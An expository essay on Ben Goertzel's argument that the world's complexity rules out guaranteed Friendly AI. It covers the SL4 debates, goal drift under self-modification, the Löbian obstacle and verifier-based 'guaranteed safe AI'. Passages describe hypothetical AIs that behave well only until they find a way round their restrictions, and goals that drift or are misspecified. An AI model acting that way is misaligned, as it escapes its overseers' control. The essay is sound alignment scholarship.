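# Ben Goertzel's argument that the complexity of the world rules out guaranteed Friendly AI

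## Friendly AI and the demand for a guarantee

In 2006 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel posted on his website an essay whose title begins *Apparent Limitations on the "AI Friendliness" and Related Concepts*. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced the term "Friendly AI" for advanced AI that reliably acts for the benefit of humans. Goertzel had no moral objection to this aim, but he thought it "very likely to be unachievable for basic conceptual reasons", which, as the rest of the title indicates, had to do with the complexity of the world. Kaj Sotala quoted the sentence in a comment on ChrisHallquist's post *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012).

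Both men had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and solve problems across many domains at or above the human level. Nobody had built such a system when they began to argue, so they relied on theories of mind, analogies and small experiments.

### What Yudkowsky was asking for

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published his near-book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defines Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour and leaves the mechanism open, so a Friendly AI need not have anything like the human instinct for friendship. Yudkowsky's informal description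 included the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", and he added that this would make sense to his fellow humans but not to an infant AI.

He meant the definition to cover every system past the planning threshold, however far past it. An AI that can write software can rewrite itself, and each new version can do the same, in a process called recursive self-modification. Yudkowsky thought that this and other advantages, such as faster hardware, might take an AI enormously beyond the human level, and quickly by human standards.

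Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a self-modifying AI will stay friendly. A test examines only the current version, and after a thousand rewrites nobody has examined the version that is running. That version may also be cleverer than its examiners. Yudkowsky therefore made it a design rule that no solution may depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions may work well for a while but "will fail utterly in the long term". An AI that behaves only because it has not yet found a way round its restrictions would pass every test until it found one. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force.

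If each rewrite has a small, independent chance *p* of damaging the system's goal, the chance that the goal is still intact after *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is one in a million, the goal has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million, and less than one chance in twenty thousand of surviving ten million. Testers would need some three million clean trials to be 95 per cent confident that *p* is that low. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. A system that caught and repaired damage to its own goals would do far better. Yudkowsky hoped for something along these lines, because an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness has a reason to choose rewrites that preserve it.

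Early in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine perfection before considering tradeoffs. The designers of perfect software would know that it was perfectly reliable and could explain why to people who do not program. A perfect Friendly AI "creates zero risk and causes no anxiety in the programmers". He added in a footnote that a real programmer should keep a "professionally paranoid awareness of the risks" whatever the evidence so far. The passage treats zero risk as an ideal to aim for and does not mention mathematical proof.

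### Proof, high probability and better odds

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) traced the later idea that AGI designs might be "provably Friendly" to Yudkowsky's 2006 writing. The proof could be mathematical or a very tight verbal argument. Either way, the designers would establish that the system is Friendly before switching it on, rather than infer it from a record of good behavior.

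A drawer of socks shows how a guarantee differs from weaker kinds of assurance. Suppose someone dressing in the dark wants a matching pair, and the drawer holds only black socks and white ones. If she takes three, at least two must match, because there are only two colours. She can prove this without opening the drawer. If she takes only two, from a drawer with ninety-nine black socks and one white, she has a 98 per cent chance of a pair, which is a high probability but not a certainty. If the drawer holds ten of each colour, two socks match about 47 per cent of the time. Replacing five of the white socks with black ones raises this to about 61 per cent, which improves her odds but still doesn't guarantee a match on any given day.

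The proof is the strongest of these assurances, but it depends on the drawer holding only two colours of sock. If somebody has dropped in a grey one, three socks can all differ in colour, even though every step of the reasoning was valid.

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that anyone could be strongly certain about the future behaviour of beings far more intelligent than humans, and looked instead for ways to make AGI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly".

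### A builder's doubts, 2001 to 2004

Goertzel approached the question as someone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He earned a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University in 1989, according to *Goertzel CV May 2021*, and went on to design an AGI system called Novamente and its open-source successor, OpenCog. He was also an early admirer of Yudkowsky's work. The front matter of *Creating Friendly AI* quotes him calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The two met to talk, and they argued on SL4, a futurist mailing list where much of the early debate about Friendly AI took place.

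In March 2002 Goertzel sent the list a draft section of a book about Novamente. Goertzel (2002) explained in *Novamente goal system* that the system's MaximizeFriendliness component came very close to Yudkowsky's concept. Novamente had no built-in ranking of goals, but its programmers could imitate one by constantly feeding activation to this component and encouraging the system to represent its other goals as subgoals of Friendliness. Goertzel therefore thought he could install roughly what Yudkowsky wanted, but he doubted that it would last.

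Goertzel worried that an AI modifying itself with the aim of staying Friendly could make a mistake that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use that damaged judgement to assess its next revision, so it would have no reliable way to notice the loss, and further errors could build on the first. Goertzel thought it "almost inevitable" that such an error would happen at some point. He then argued that even without an error, the AI's notion of Friendliness might change little by little through modifications that each worked as intended, a process called goal drift. Yudkowsky's intuition, as Goertzel reported it, was that an AI intelligent enough to revise itself well would reason too accurately for its goal to degrade, but Goertzel was not so sure.

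One could try to repair the scheme by giving the AI a second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change. Goertzel answered that a concept in a mind like Novamente's gets its meaning from its links to a huge number of other concepts, and a serious self-modification alters many of those. The Friendliness component could look exactly the same afterwards but mean something else, much as a dictionary entry can keep its wording while the words in it change meaning. He suggested that continual contact with Friendly humans might hold the meaning in place, since people who often deal with one another tend to keep their concepts aligned, but he called this "not a demonstrable panacea".

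In an exchange with Yudkowsky a year earlier, which he posted in his web diary *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (2001), Goertzel had guessed that an AI's drifting goals would end up at indifference to humans. He explained this in terms of attractors, the states into which a changing system tends to settle. An attractor's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. Goertzel had experimented with genetic algorithms, programs that evolve solutions by copying, varying and selecting them, and had found that the starting point hardly mattered because the populations ended up in the large basins. If indifference has a larger basin than friendliness, successive generations of AI will reach it even if the first programmers did everything right. He expected AIs to find one another more interesting than people, until friendliness to humans was "number 5,347 on their priority list", but he did not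 expect them to become murderous.

Yudkowsky replied that evolution needs imperfect copying. He argued that a Friendly AI might see no reason to copy itself, and if it did, he saw no reason why it would let the part responsible for Friendliness vary. Goertzel answered that an AI unsure about some change to itself would sensibly try the change on a clone first, so its urge to improve would lead to imperfect copies. He conceded that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help would probably want Friendly offspring, but doubted that this would still be true ninety-nine generations later. Genetic algorithms provide only limited evidence here, because nothing in their populations foresees where the population is heading or guards a goal against change, and the two men disagreed about whether an intelligent AI would do these things.

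By May 2002 Goertzel thought that abstract values would survive self-modification better than concrete ones. In *Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002) he relied on his "dual network" hypothesis, which holds that minds tend to arrange themselves so that abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and control them. "Be good to humans" is a concrete value, but Yudkowsky had put it at the top and derived more general values from it. Goertzel predicted that self-modification would sooner or later overturn this arrangement because it was so unnatural to the system.

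Goertzel also had a practical objection. Programmers can define values such as the creation of new patterns mathematically and wire them into a young system from the start. They cannot do this with human happiness, because the system must first learn what happiness is, and by then its mind may be too complex for anyone to adjust reliably.

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) called his preferred abstract values Voluntary Joyous Growth. The principle is to maximise happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's "humaneness", roughly what humans at their best wish they were, and strongly suspected that no AI could retain values so specific to one species through repeated, radical self-improvement. He acknowledged that happiness and growth alone would probably not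 preserve the human race. Choice gives humans some protection, but it must be weighed against happiness and growth, and when wills conflict the principle favours the one that leads to more of both. Even if Goertzel was right that abstract values last longer, they are different from the benevolence to humans that Yudkowsky wanted to secure.

In 2002 Goertzel wrote that no existing framework could put a probability on the failures he feared. Yudkowsky seemed to think their probability fairly low, while Goertzel thought it "extremely high". He offered "no guarantee" for his own approach either. In 2004 he said that it was not clear how to make an AI's basic goals persist through successive rewritings "even probabilistically", which casts doubt on a ninety-eight-in-a-hundred assurance as well as on proof. He wanted to settle the matter by experimenting on simple self-modifying systems. In *Metagoals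 Endowing* (2024), he proposed mathematical methods for keeping goals stable but still did not expect a full solution that was both general and realistic.

### The essay of 2006

In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, quoted Yudkowsky's announcement that the chapter had replaced the 2001 text as the standard introduction to Friendly AI. Complexity was also under discussion on SL4 that summer, when Richard Loosemore argued in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* that mathematics can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible systems.

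In his essay of the same year, Goertzel still preferred to guide an AI's long-term development by abstract properties such as compassion, growth and choice, an approach he contrasted with Friendly AI in a passage that Sotala also quoted. It is less clear how much he meant to rule out when he called Friendly AI unachievable. He introduced the term broadly, for powerful AIs that are beneficent "rather than malevolent or indifferent to humans", and on that definition he would be denying that a powerful AI can be good to people at all. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey that lists the essay, Sotala and Yampolskiy took him to be using the term more narrowly, for designs of Yudkowsky's type, in which every other value derives from the goal of benefiting humans. That reading fits what he had written in 2002 and 2004. His paper with Pitt contains a weaker claim, that Friendly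 AI cannot be achieved "provably" or with any other guarantee, though good odds may be achievable. This version is the easiest to defend, and the complexity of the world bears most directly on it, because a guarantee about what an AI will bring about depends on predicting what its actions will do.

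## Why Goertzel thinks a complex world rules out a proof

In October 2010 Goertzel published a post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The idea was that an AGI built without a proof of safety would very probably bring about the end of the human race. Goertzel complained that he could find no clear logical argument for this and had to construct one himself. His own case against such a proof needs some construction too. The full text of the 2006 essay is hard to come by, and it may have put things differently, but his writings of 2002, 2010 and 2012 suggest an argument along these lines:

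1. Friendliness is a matter of effects. An AI is Friendly if what it does in the world benefits humans.
2. A proof about effects needs a specification, which states formally what counts as a benefit, and a world model, which describes formally the environment in which the AI acts.
3. The world is too complex, and physics too incomplete, for anyone to write an adequate model.
4. Self-modification multiplies the cases that the proof has to cover.
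5. So nobody can feasibly guarantee that an advanced AI will be Friendly.

Most of this argument comes from Goertzel and Pitt, who found it unclear how far anyone could prove Friendliness without referring to a particular environment. If the proof does depend on the physical environment, they argued, someone has to formalise that environment, which is hard because the world is complex and we lack a complete, consistent theory of physics. They did not mention self-modification at this point; that step comes from Goertzel's 2002 worries about goal drift.

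The argument ties Friendliness to an AI's effects by definition. This fits Yudkowsky's 2001 definition, although he told Goertzel in 2010 that the proof he had in mind would cover only the AI's own reasoning. The need for a specification and a world model follows from logic, since no one can prove anything about floods from axioms that don't mention water. The claim that nobody can write an adequate model is practical, because it depends on what people can measure, compute and discover, and it could turn out to be false. The conclusion is therefore practical too, and Goertzel and Pitt offered it as their "current perspective", adding that they would love to be proven wrong.

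### What a world model has to contain

Goertzel wrote the problem down as a pair of equations in *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), a post on his blog. With S for the current state of the AI and E for the current state of its environment, they amount to this:

next S = q(S, E)

next E = r(S, E)

The function q gives the AI's next state and r gives the environment's next state. Both depend on the current states of the AI and the environment. The function G measures how well things go in the environment over time, and a set of constraints, C, limits what may happen there. G and C together make up the specification. The world model is r and whatever anyone knows about E, which Goertzel thought it best to treat as partly random and not fully known.

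Guaranteeing Friendliness under this formulation would require showing that C holds and G stays high in every state the environment might be in. Goertzel called the problem of maximising G within C "incredibly (indeed, uncomputably) hard" in the general case, meaning that no program can solve every instance of it. Particular instances may still be easy, and he then asked which kinds of system S would make the problem manageable.

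The environment may also contain things that no designer would think to include in the model. Goertzel imagined aliens who annihilate any planet that gives rise to a being with an IQ over 1,000. Even an AI with impeccable goals would then bring disaster on its planet by existing. He thought it sensible to assume such cases away, as long as the proof's author states the assumption. Less exotic omissions are harder to deal with. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Goertzel in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures with values different from ours. If he is right, a proof about one AI would also have to account for its competitors.

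Incomplete physics is a worse problem in one respect, because the designers may have the wrong r and not know it. Goertzel thought the best anyone could hope for was a proof like those people in the 1800s could have given that nuclear weapons and quantum teleportation were impossible. A chemist of that time who assumed that chemical reactions were the only source of energy in matter could have proved an upper limit on the explosive power of a kilogram of anything. The reasoning might have been faultless, but the complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases millions of times more energy than a kilogram of any chemical explosive.

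Goertzel applied the same point to computers in remarks quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Proofs in the theory of computation are about mathematical machines, but real machines obey the laws of physics, and people's understanding of those laws changes from time to time. A proof of safety based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

He sometimes took this doubt much further. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, he described the belief that past patterns will continue into the future as an act of faith. If so, no number of observations can turn a physical law into an axiom, and every proof about the world depends on some law continuing to hold. The same is true of proofs about bridges, and most people accept engineers' guarantees for those, so Goertzel needs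 a reason to think that AGI is a harder case. Probably the best one is that engineers keep a bridge within the conditions under which they have tested its materials, whereas an agent much cleverer than its designers might discover new physics and use it.

Proofs also fail for more ordinary reasons, such as wrong assumptions. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of cryptography, where researchers have proved many communications protocols secure and attackers have later broken their implementations. The proofs were correct, but their assumptions did not match how the protocols worked in practice. A protocol has only a few rules, all written by people. A model of everything that an AGI might affect would leave far more room for this kind of mistake. Sotala and Yampolskiy still thought that formal verification was "the only way of achieving high confidence" in a system's safety, and that researchers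 should at least attempt it.

### When the laws are known and forecasts still fail

A complete physics would not make the world predictable, because forecasts can fail even when the law is simple and fully known. One example, not Goertzel's, starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. The rule contains no randomness, but if x is written as sin²θ, each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it.

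Suppose someone knows the starting value to within 10^−12, or one part in a trillion. After 40 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2^40, also about a trillion, so it is as large as the whole range from 0 to 1 and the forecast is useless. A measurement a thousand times finer adds only about ten more steps, since 2^10 is roughly a thousand. Forecasting 400 steps ahead would require knowing the starting value to about 120 decimal places. The atmosphere also magnifies small errors, and if economies and governments behave even partly like this, nobody can work out in detail what an AI's actions will lead to decades later.

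It is still possible to prove some things about the outcome. Nobody can predict the value of x after a hundred steps, but it is easy to prove that it will be between 0 and 1, because 4x(1 − x) always lies in that range when x does. Averages are also predictable. From almost any starting value, x is below 0.1 about a fifth of the time.

Control also takes much less foresight than forecasting. If x starts very near 0.75 and nobody interferes, its distance from 0.75 roughly doubles at each step until x is no longer close to that value. Someone who can measure x to within 10^−12 and adjust it slightly at every step can correct each deviation as it appears and keep x near 0.75 indefinitely. An AI that watches the results of its actions and corrects them is in much the same position.

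All of this depends on having the right rule. If the true rule were 4.01x(1 − x), an error of a quarter of one per cent, almost every starting value would eventually leave the range from 0 to 1, usually within a hundred steps, and x would then fall towards minus infinity. The proof that x stays in range would still be valid for the assumed rule, but it wouldn't apply to the real one. I think the risk of having the wrong rule is the better argument for Goertzel's conclusion.

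 The unpredictability of chaotic systems leaves room for bounds, averages and correction, but a wrong model can undo all three.

Complexity limits the AI as well as its designers. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Anderson's suggestion that the unpredictability of the world limits how intelligent anything can effectively be. They also discuss Wallach's question of how a machine could calculate the consequences of its actions when the effects "cascade in never-ending interactions". They answer that some of these problems may be less daunting than they look, because anyone who builds an AGI will have had to solve them anyway.

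A machine that plans in the real world must have a workable model of it, but its designers cannot consult that model for a proof, because the proof has to come before the machine runs. A model can also be good enough for planning without being good enough for proof. A doctor, for example, may choose treatments well and still be unable to prove that any particular patient will recover.

### Adding up the risks of self-modification

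Small risks that never shrink add up, which seems to support Goertzel's argument, but if the risks shrink fast enough, the total chance of failure can stay small. Two examples, neither of them Goertzel's, show the difference. If each self-modification carries an independent 0.1 per cent risk, an AI has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 of them with its goals intact. If the first modification carries a 0.1 per cent risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the risks add up to no more than 0.2 per cent, however many modifications there are. The chance of at least one failure cannot exceed that sum, so the AI has at least a 99.8 per cent chance of never failing.

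The risks must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the risk of the *n*th modification is 0.1 per cent divided by *n*, the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain. Even so, the chance of survival would fall to one half only after about 10^300 modifications, more than any real system will ever make.

Compounding alone therefore does not show that a guarantee is impossible. Goertzel's argument also requires the risks to stay high, which he had expected in 2002 and Yudkowsky had not. The arithmetic can even be a reason to look for a proof, since designers who expect a constant risk to end in disaster have good reason to try to remove it.

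A proof can also cover a large number of cases, even infinitely many. Mathematicians often do this by proving that the first case has some property and that whenever one case has it, the next does too. This method becomes difficult if later versions of the AI differ from earlier ones in ways that matter to the proof. For example, a more capable version may be able to affect parts of the world that earlier versions could not, and the world model then has to cover those parts as well.

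Goertzel noticed that his equations might seem to exclude self-modification, because q and r never change. He had tried the alternative "next S = S(S)", in which the AI's current state is the function that produces its next state, but was not sure it added anything. One can instead treat q and r as the laws of physics, which an AI obeys however often it rewrites itself. This keeps the equations simple but makes the proof depend even more on getting the physics right.

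### The arguments about emergence on SL4

An AI can be too complex to predict even in a simple world, and members of SL4 were arguing about this before Goertzel wrote his essay. In September 2005, Goertzel defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as behaviour of a whole system that people could in principle predict from the behaviour of its parts, but only through extremely difficult computation. Michael Wilson (2005) quoted this definition in *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?* and defended trying to design AGI so that at least its goals would be predictable. Wilson was speaking for himself and, to a lesser extent, the Singularity Institute.

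Wilson agreed that nobody could predict everything an AGI would think or do. He wanted to be sure only that its optimisation targets, the outcomes it works towards, would never leave a certain region, much as one can be sure that x stays between 0 and 1 without knowing its exact value. He accepted any amount of emergence within that region. He hoped to keep the targets there by restricting how the AI's parts could interact, so that rational parts always combined into a rational whole. He insisted on a technical argument because people who feel confident that something will work, but cannot explain why, are usually wrong.

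Wilson thought such a design was probably possible with unlimited computing power. He saw the critical question as whether anyone could make it run on a realistic computer, and he knew of nobody else working on that. He was preparing a demonstration but did not yet have one. If the task proved impossible, he was willing to fall back on the best probabilistic methods, but he thought many people dismissed it too quickly to get on with the "fun stuff" of designing AGI. Even if he had succeeded, his bound would have applied only to the AI's goals, and an AI with steady goals can still do harm if it is mistaken about the world.

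Loosemore took a much gloomier view in August 2006. He argued that when many adaptive parts interact, the behaviour of the whole usually can't be derived from the rules for the parts. His example was Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. He believed that nobody would ever find equations that turn these rules into a list of all the regular patterns they produce. He concluded that if a working AGI is complex in this way, absolute guarantees of Friendliness are impossible, though he allowed that there might be other indications of it. He admitted that an AGI might not be complex in his sense. Some behaviour in the Game of Life can also be proved. For example, anyone can check that the pattern called a glider, alone on an endless grid, will move one cell diagonally every four steps for ever.

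Wilson wrote before the essay appeared, and Loosemore was answering Yudkowsky. No direct reply to the essay on SL4 has come to light.

### Missing mathematics and a vague goal

Goertzel and Pitt named two other obstacles to a proof, and both would remain even in a world simple enough to model completely. One is that the proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave a reason to think that some of those advances may never be made. He showed that powerful prediction algorithms must be complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity, Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits how far they can be analysed. Under that theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

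In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, Goertzel made a related argument about algorithmic information, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a system. If an AGI contains more algorithmic information than any set of axioms that humans can comprehend, he argued, humans will be unable to understand proofs about many of its interesting properties. They might still understand proofs about others, however, and designers who want to prove a particular property can choose a design that makes it easier to prove.

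The other obstacle is that nobody has defined Friendliness precisely enough to prove anything about it. In an example Sotala and Yampolskiy borrowed from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, an AGI might have a rule that it is no crime to kill someone painlessly, for the sake of some other good, if the person is going to die in a microsecond anyway. The rule sounds fairly harmless unless the AGI can redefine millennia as seconds. Wilson also separated defining the goal from making it last. He was quite sceptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about what goals a Friendly AI should have, but supported his work on verifying that an AI would keep its goals.

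Nobody has shown that these obstacles can't be overcome. *On Controllability of AI* quotes another writer who suspected that no one could prove that arbitrarily powerful AIs are friendly. This writer thought Goertzel shared the underlying intuition that proving anything non-trivial about an extremely complex system is most likely impossible. But the writer considered the question open, because "trying to prove that you can't prove friendliness is also hard".

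## Whether safety can be proved without predicting the world

Goertzel's argument assumes that a proof of Friendliness has to cover the effects of an AI's actions. Yudkowsky wanted to prove something about the AI's goals instead, and in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006) he used chess to explain why this might be enough. Someone playing against a stronger opponent can't predict the opponent's moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well. But she can predict that she will lose, because she knows what her opponent is aiming for and how good he is at getting it.

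In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was too weak a chess player to tell Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. He would guess the same next move for both, but he would expect Kasparov to win if they played each other.

Predicting the winner still takes a good deal of knowledge. The weaker player has to know that her opponent wants to win, since a master who is letting a child beat him will lose despite his skill. Yudkowsky stated this condition himself, and it is why he wanted to prove that an AI has the right goal and keeps it. The weaker player also has to know the rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. Nobody can identify similar limits on what an AGI might do in the real world.

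Even in chess, the prediction that the stronger player will win is not certain to be right. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above her opponent can be expected to score about 91 per cent of the points. The ratings are based on earlier games, but designers who want a proof of safety before they switch on an AGI have no record of its past behaviour.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky also replies to the worry that designers will be wrong about the world. He imagines that Charles Babbage lived before Copernicus and that the programmers of the day built an AGI. The AGI could correct its makers' belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, provided they understood inference better than astronomy. Designers would then need to give the AI a sound method of learning about the world, and could leave the world model to it.

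This is probably the best answer to Goertzel's point about incomplete physics, but an AI might do serious harm before it learned what it needed to know. Self-modification might also damage the way it learns. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) found in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that changes which improve an agent's performance can erode the statistical conditions it needs to learn reliably. A proof of safety would have to show that the AI preserves those conditions as well as its goal.

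The goal can also be wrong. Hibbard proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that their designers then hard-wire what they learned as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that the trained network might count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling human. During development the AI could produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem to work. Once it was powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Even a correct proof that such an AI would keep its goal each time it rewrote itself would not show that the goal was safe.

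In an online discussion in 2012, Yudkowsky said he wanted to stop the small risks of self-modification from adding up, and denied that he was after perfect safety. Self-modification starts inside a computer chip, where events are highly deterministic, so he thought exact methods might remove the separate risk at each rewrite. He also thought high standards help designers find their mistakes. He had seen many safety ideas that their inventors gave a 40 per cent chance of working and that he was sure had no chance. In his view, people content with 40 per cent never look hard enough to find the flaw. That is a good reason to attempt a proof even if nobody ever completes one, and Goertzel could accept it without expecting a guarantee.

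### An AI that proves its rewrites safe

The obvious way to remove the risk from self-modification is to build an agent that accepts only the rewrites it can prove safe. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares, who worked at MIRI, described a simple agent of this kind. One part, the suggester, is intelligent but not fully trustworthy, and proposes actions. Another part checks proofs. The agent also has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. The suggester has to supply a formal proof of this statement about any action *a* that it proposes:

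EU(*a*) ≥ EU(fallback)

EU is expected utility, the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. The agent does *a* if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. It also needs a proof before it can rewrite itself. The design borrows its aim from Goertzel, who had written of AGI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The suggester is meant to make the agent beneficial, and the fallback is meant to keep it from being destructive.

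Now suppose that the agent wants to rewrite itself into a successor built on the same plan. A person would justify the rewrite like this:

1. The successor will either do its own fallback or do something that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever it has proved is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback.
4. Its fallback is at least as good as the present one, so the rewrite is safe.

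For the second step, an agent that reasons within a formal theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules, and whose successor also uses T, has to prove in T that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out if T is consistent. According to the theorem, if T proves "if S is provable in T, then S is true", then T also proves S itself. Let S be the statement that 0 = 1. If T proved the conditional for this S, it would also prove that 0 = 1, and from that it could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite is safe. An agent using a consistent theory therefore can't complete the second step in general, and it has to turn down rewrites that any person can see are harmless. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle.

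One might try to avoid this problem by telling the agent simply to trust its successors. Fallenstein and Soares showed how this can fail when an agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't care when. The agent reasons that if it leaves the button alone, its successor will either press it or have proved that the button will be pressed later. Since the agent concludes that the button gets pressed either way, it sees no harm in waiting. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that used probabilities instead of proofs had almost the same problem.

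Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a partial solution that uses a tower of theories. The lowest, T0, consists of the standard axioms of mathematics. T1 adds axioms stating that T0's proofs are trustworthy, T2 does the same for T1, and so on. An agent that starts with T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T0 and can't justify another in this way. Starting higher allows more rewrites, but each successor must still use a weaker theory than the one before.

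Fallenstein had also found an infinite sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next one's theorems are true, so the rewrites need never stop. The proofs cover only theorems saying that something holds at every moment, where a computer could check any single moment. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a statement if a computer can in principle simulate the environment, since it could then check for each time *t* that the AI has not destroyed the world by *t*. The result covers much of what a designer would want to guarantee, but Fallenstein and Soares claimed only that their agent could justify minor changes that left its overall architecture intact, and they considered a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

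They returned to it in a technical report, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), on "Vingean reflection", which is how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. Like the weaker chess player, such an agent can't foresee what its successor will do, so it has to judge the successor by its design. Interest in this approach has since declined. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of undated notes, lists the Löbian obstacle as one of many reasons why alignment researchers no longer rely on AIs that verify themselves by proof. It adds that a large language model is not a set of axioms, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it directly.

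Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would leave assumptions about the world inside the proof. Fallenstein and Soares said that the function EU contains essentially all of their agent's model of its environment. That model includes a probability that the boundary between the two will break down, so that the agent no longer observes and acts as the proof assumes. This might happen if somebody tampered with the hardware.

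Suppose that a rewrite is worth 0.9 if the boundary holds and nothing if it fails, while the fallback is worth 0.8. The agent can prove the rewrite acceptable if the boundary has at most a one in nine chance of failing in the agent's model. If the real chance is 30 per cent, the rewrite is worth only 0.63, and the agent will have made a bad choice based on a valid proof. Choosing a safe fallback also requires knowledge of the agent's surroundings, even though doing nothing is usually safe.

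### Proving safety relative to a model

If a safety proof has to include the world, designers can at least write down their assumptions about it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that this is how to make powerful AI safe. They would combine the two things that a proof about effects needs, a world model and a specification, with a program called a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The certificate may be a proof that the AI never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will.

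The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs. One of their examples is a system that screens DNA sequences before anyone makes them. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a poison. For each sequence, the system must check whether the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

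People are hard to model, but a safety proof doesn't always require predicting what they will do. Suppose a delivery robot travels at one metre per second, takes one second to stop, and starts braking whenever anyone is within four metres. If people walk no faster than two metres per second, the robot and a pedestrian can get at most three metres closer in that second, so the robot will stop before they touch, whatever the pedestrian decides to do. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend handling human behaviour this way, with a model that allows a set of possible behaviours and a verifier that must show the AI is safe under every one of them.

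This deals with much of the unpredictability Goertzel worried about, but the proof depends on the set being large enough. It doesn't cover a cyclist riding at six metres per second, because she is outside the robot's model. A designer can enlarge the set to include cyclists by making the robot brake earlier. For an AGI that advises governments, the set would have to include everything people might do with its advice. Almost no advice would pass if the set included all of that. If the designer left out behaviour that seemed unlikely, the proof would depend on that judgement.

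Dalrymple and colleagues gave several replies to the objection that the world may be too complex to model. One was that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, an AI that provably meets its specification for *n* steps within the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. If each step lasts a second and ε is one in a billion, the guaranteed probability is about 97 per cent over a year but only about 4 per cent over a century.

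They therefore suggested that operators might approve an AI for a limited period and verify it again before letting it continue. Yearly renewal doesn't by itself improve the overall chance of safety, since a 97 per cent chance each year still comes to just under 5 per cent over a hundred years. Renewal helps if people use each year to find out where the model is wrong.

The value of ε can't be proved within the model, because it measures how closely the model fits the world. The chemist of the 1800s, who knew nothing of fission, would have chosen a tiny ε. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted world models to allow for uncertainty that is hard to express as probabilities, but they regarded finding a satisfactory way to do this as a key challenge.

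Dalrymple and colleagues also argued that an AI able to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made a similar point, and both arguments face the same difficulties, since the AI's model may come too late for a proof or be too rough for one. To get a model in time, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed using less dangerous AI systems to write world models as computer programs, which human experts could then audit. They had no complete answer to the problem of accuracy, and they thought there might be no model of human behaviour that was both very accurate and easy for people to understand.

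Their last reply was that the objection applies to every approach to safety. Testing also relies on beliefs about the world, but a formal model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair defence of their programme, but they also conceded much of what Goertzel said. They wrote that if nobody can build an accurate enough model, it is presumably impossible in general to ensure that an AI meets its specification.

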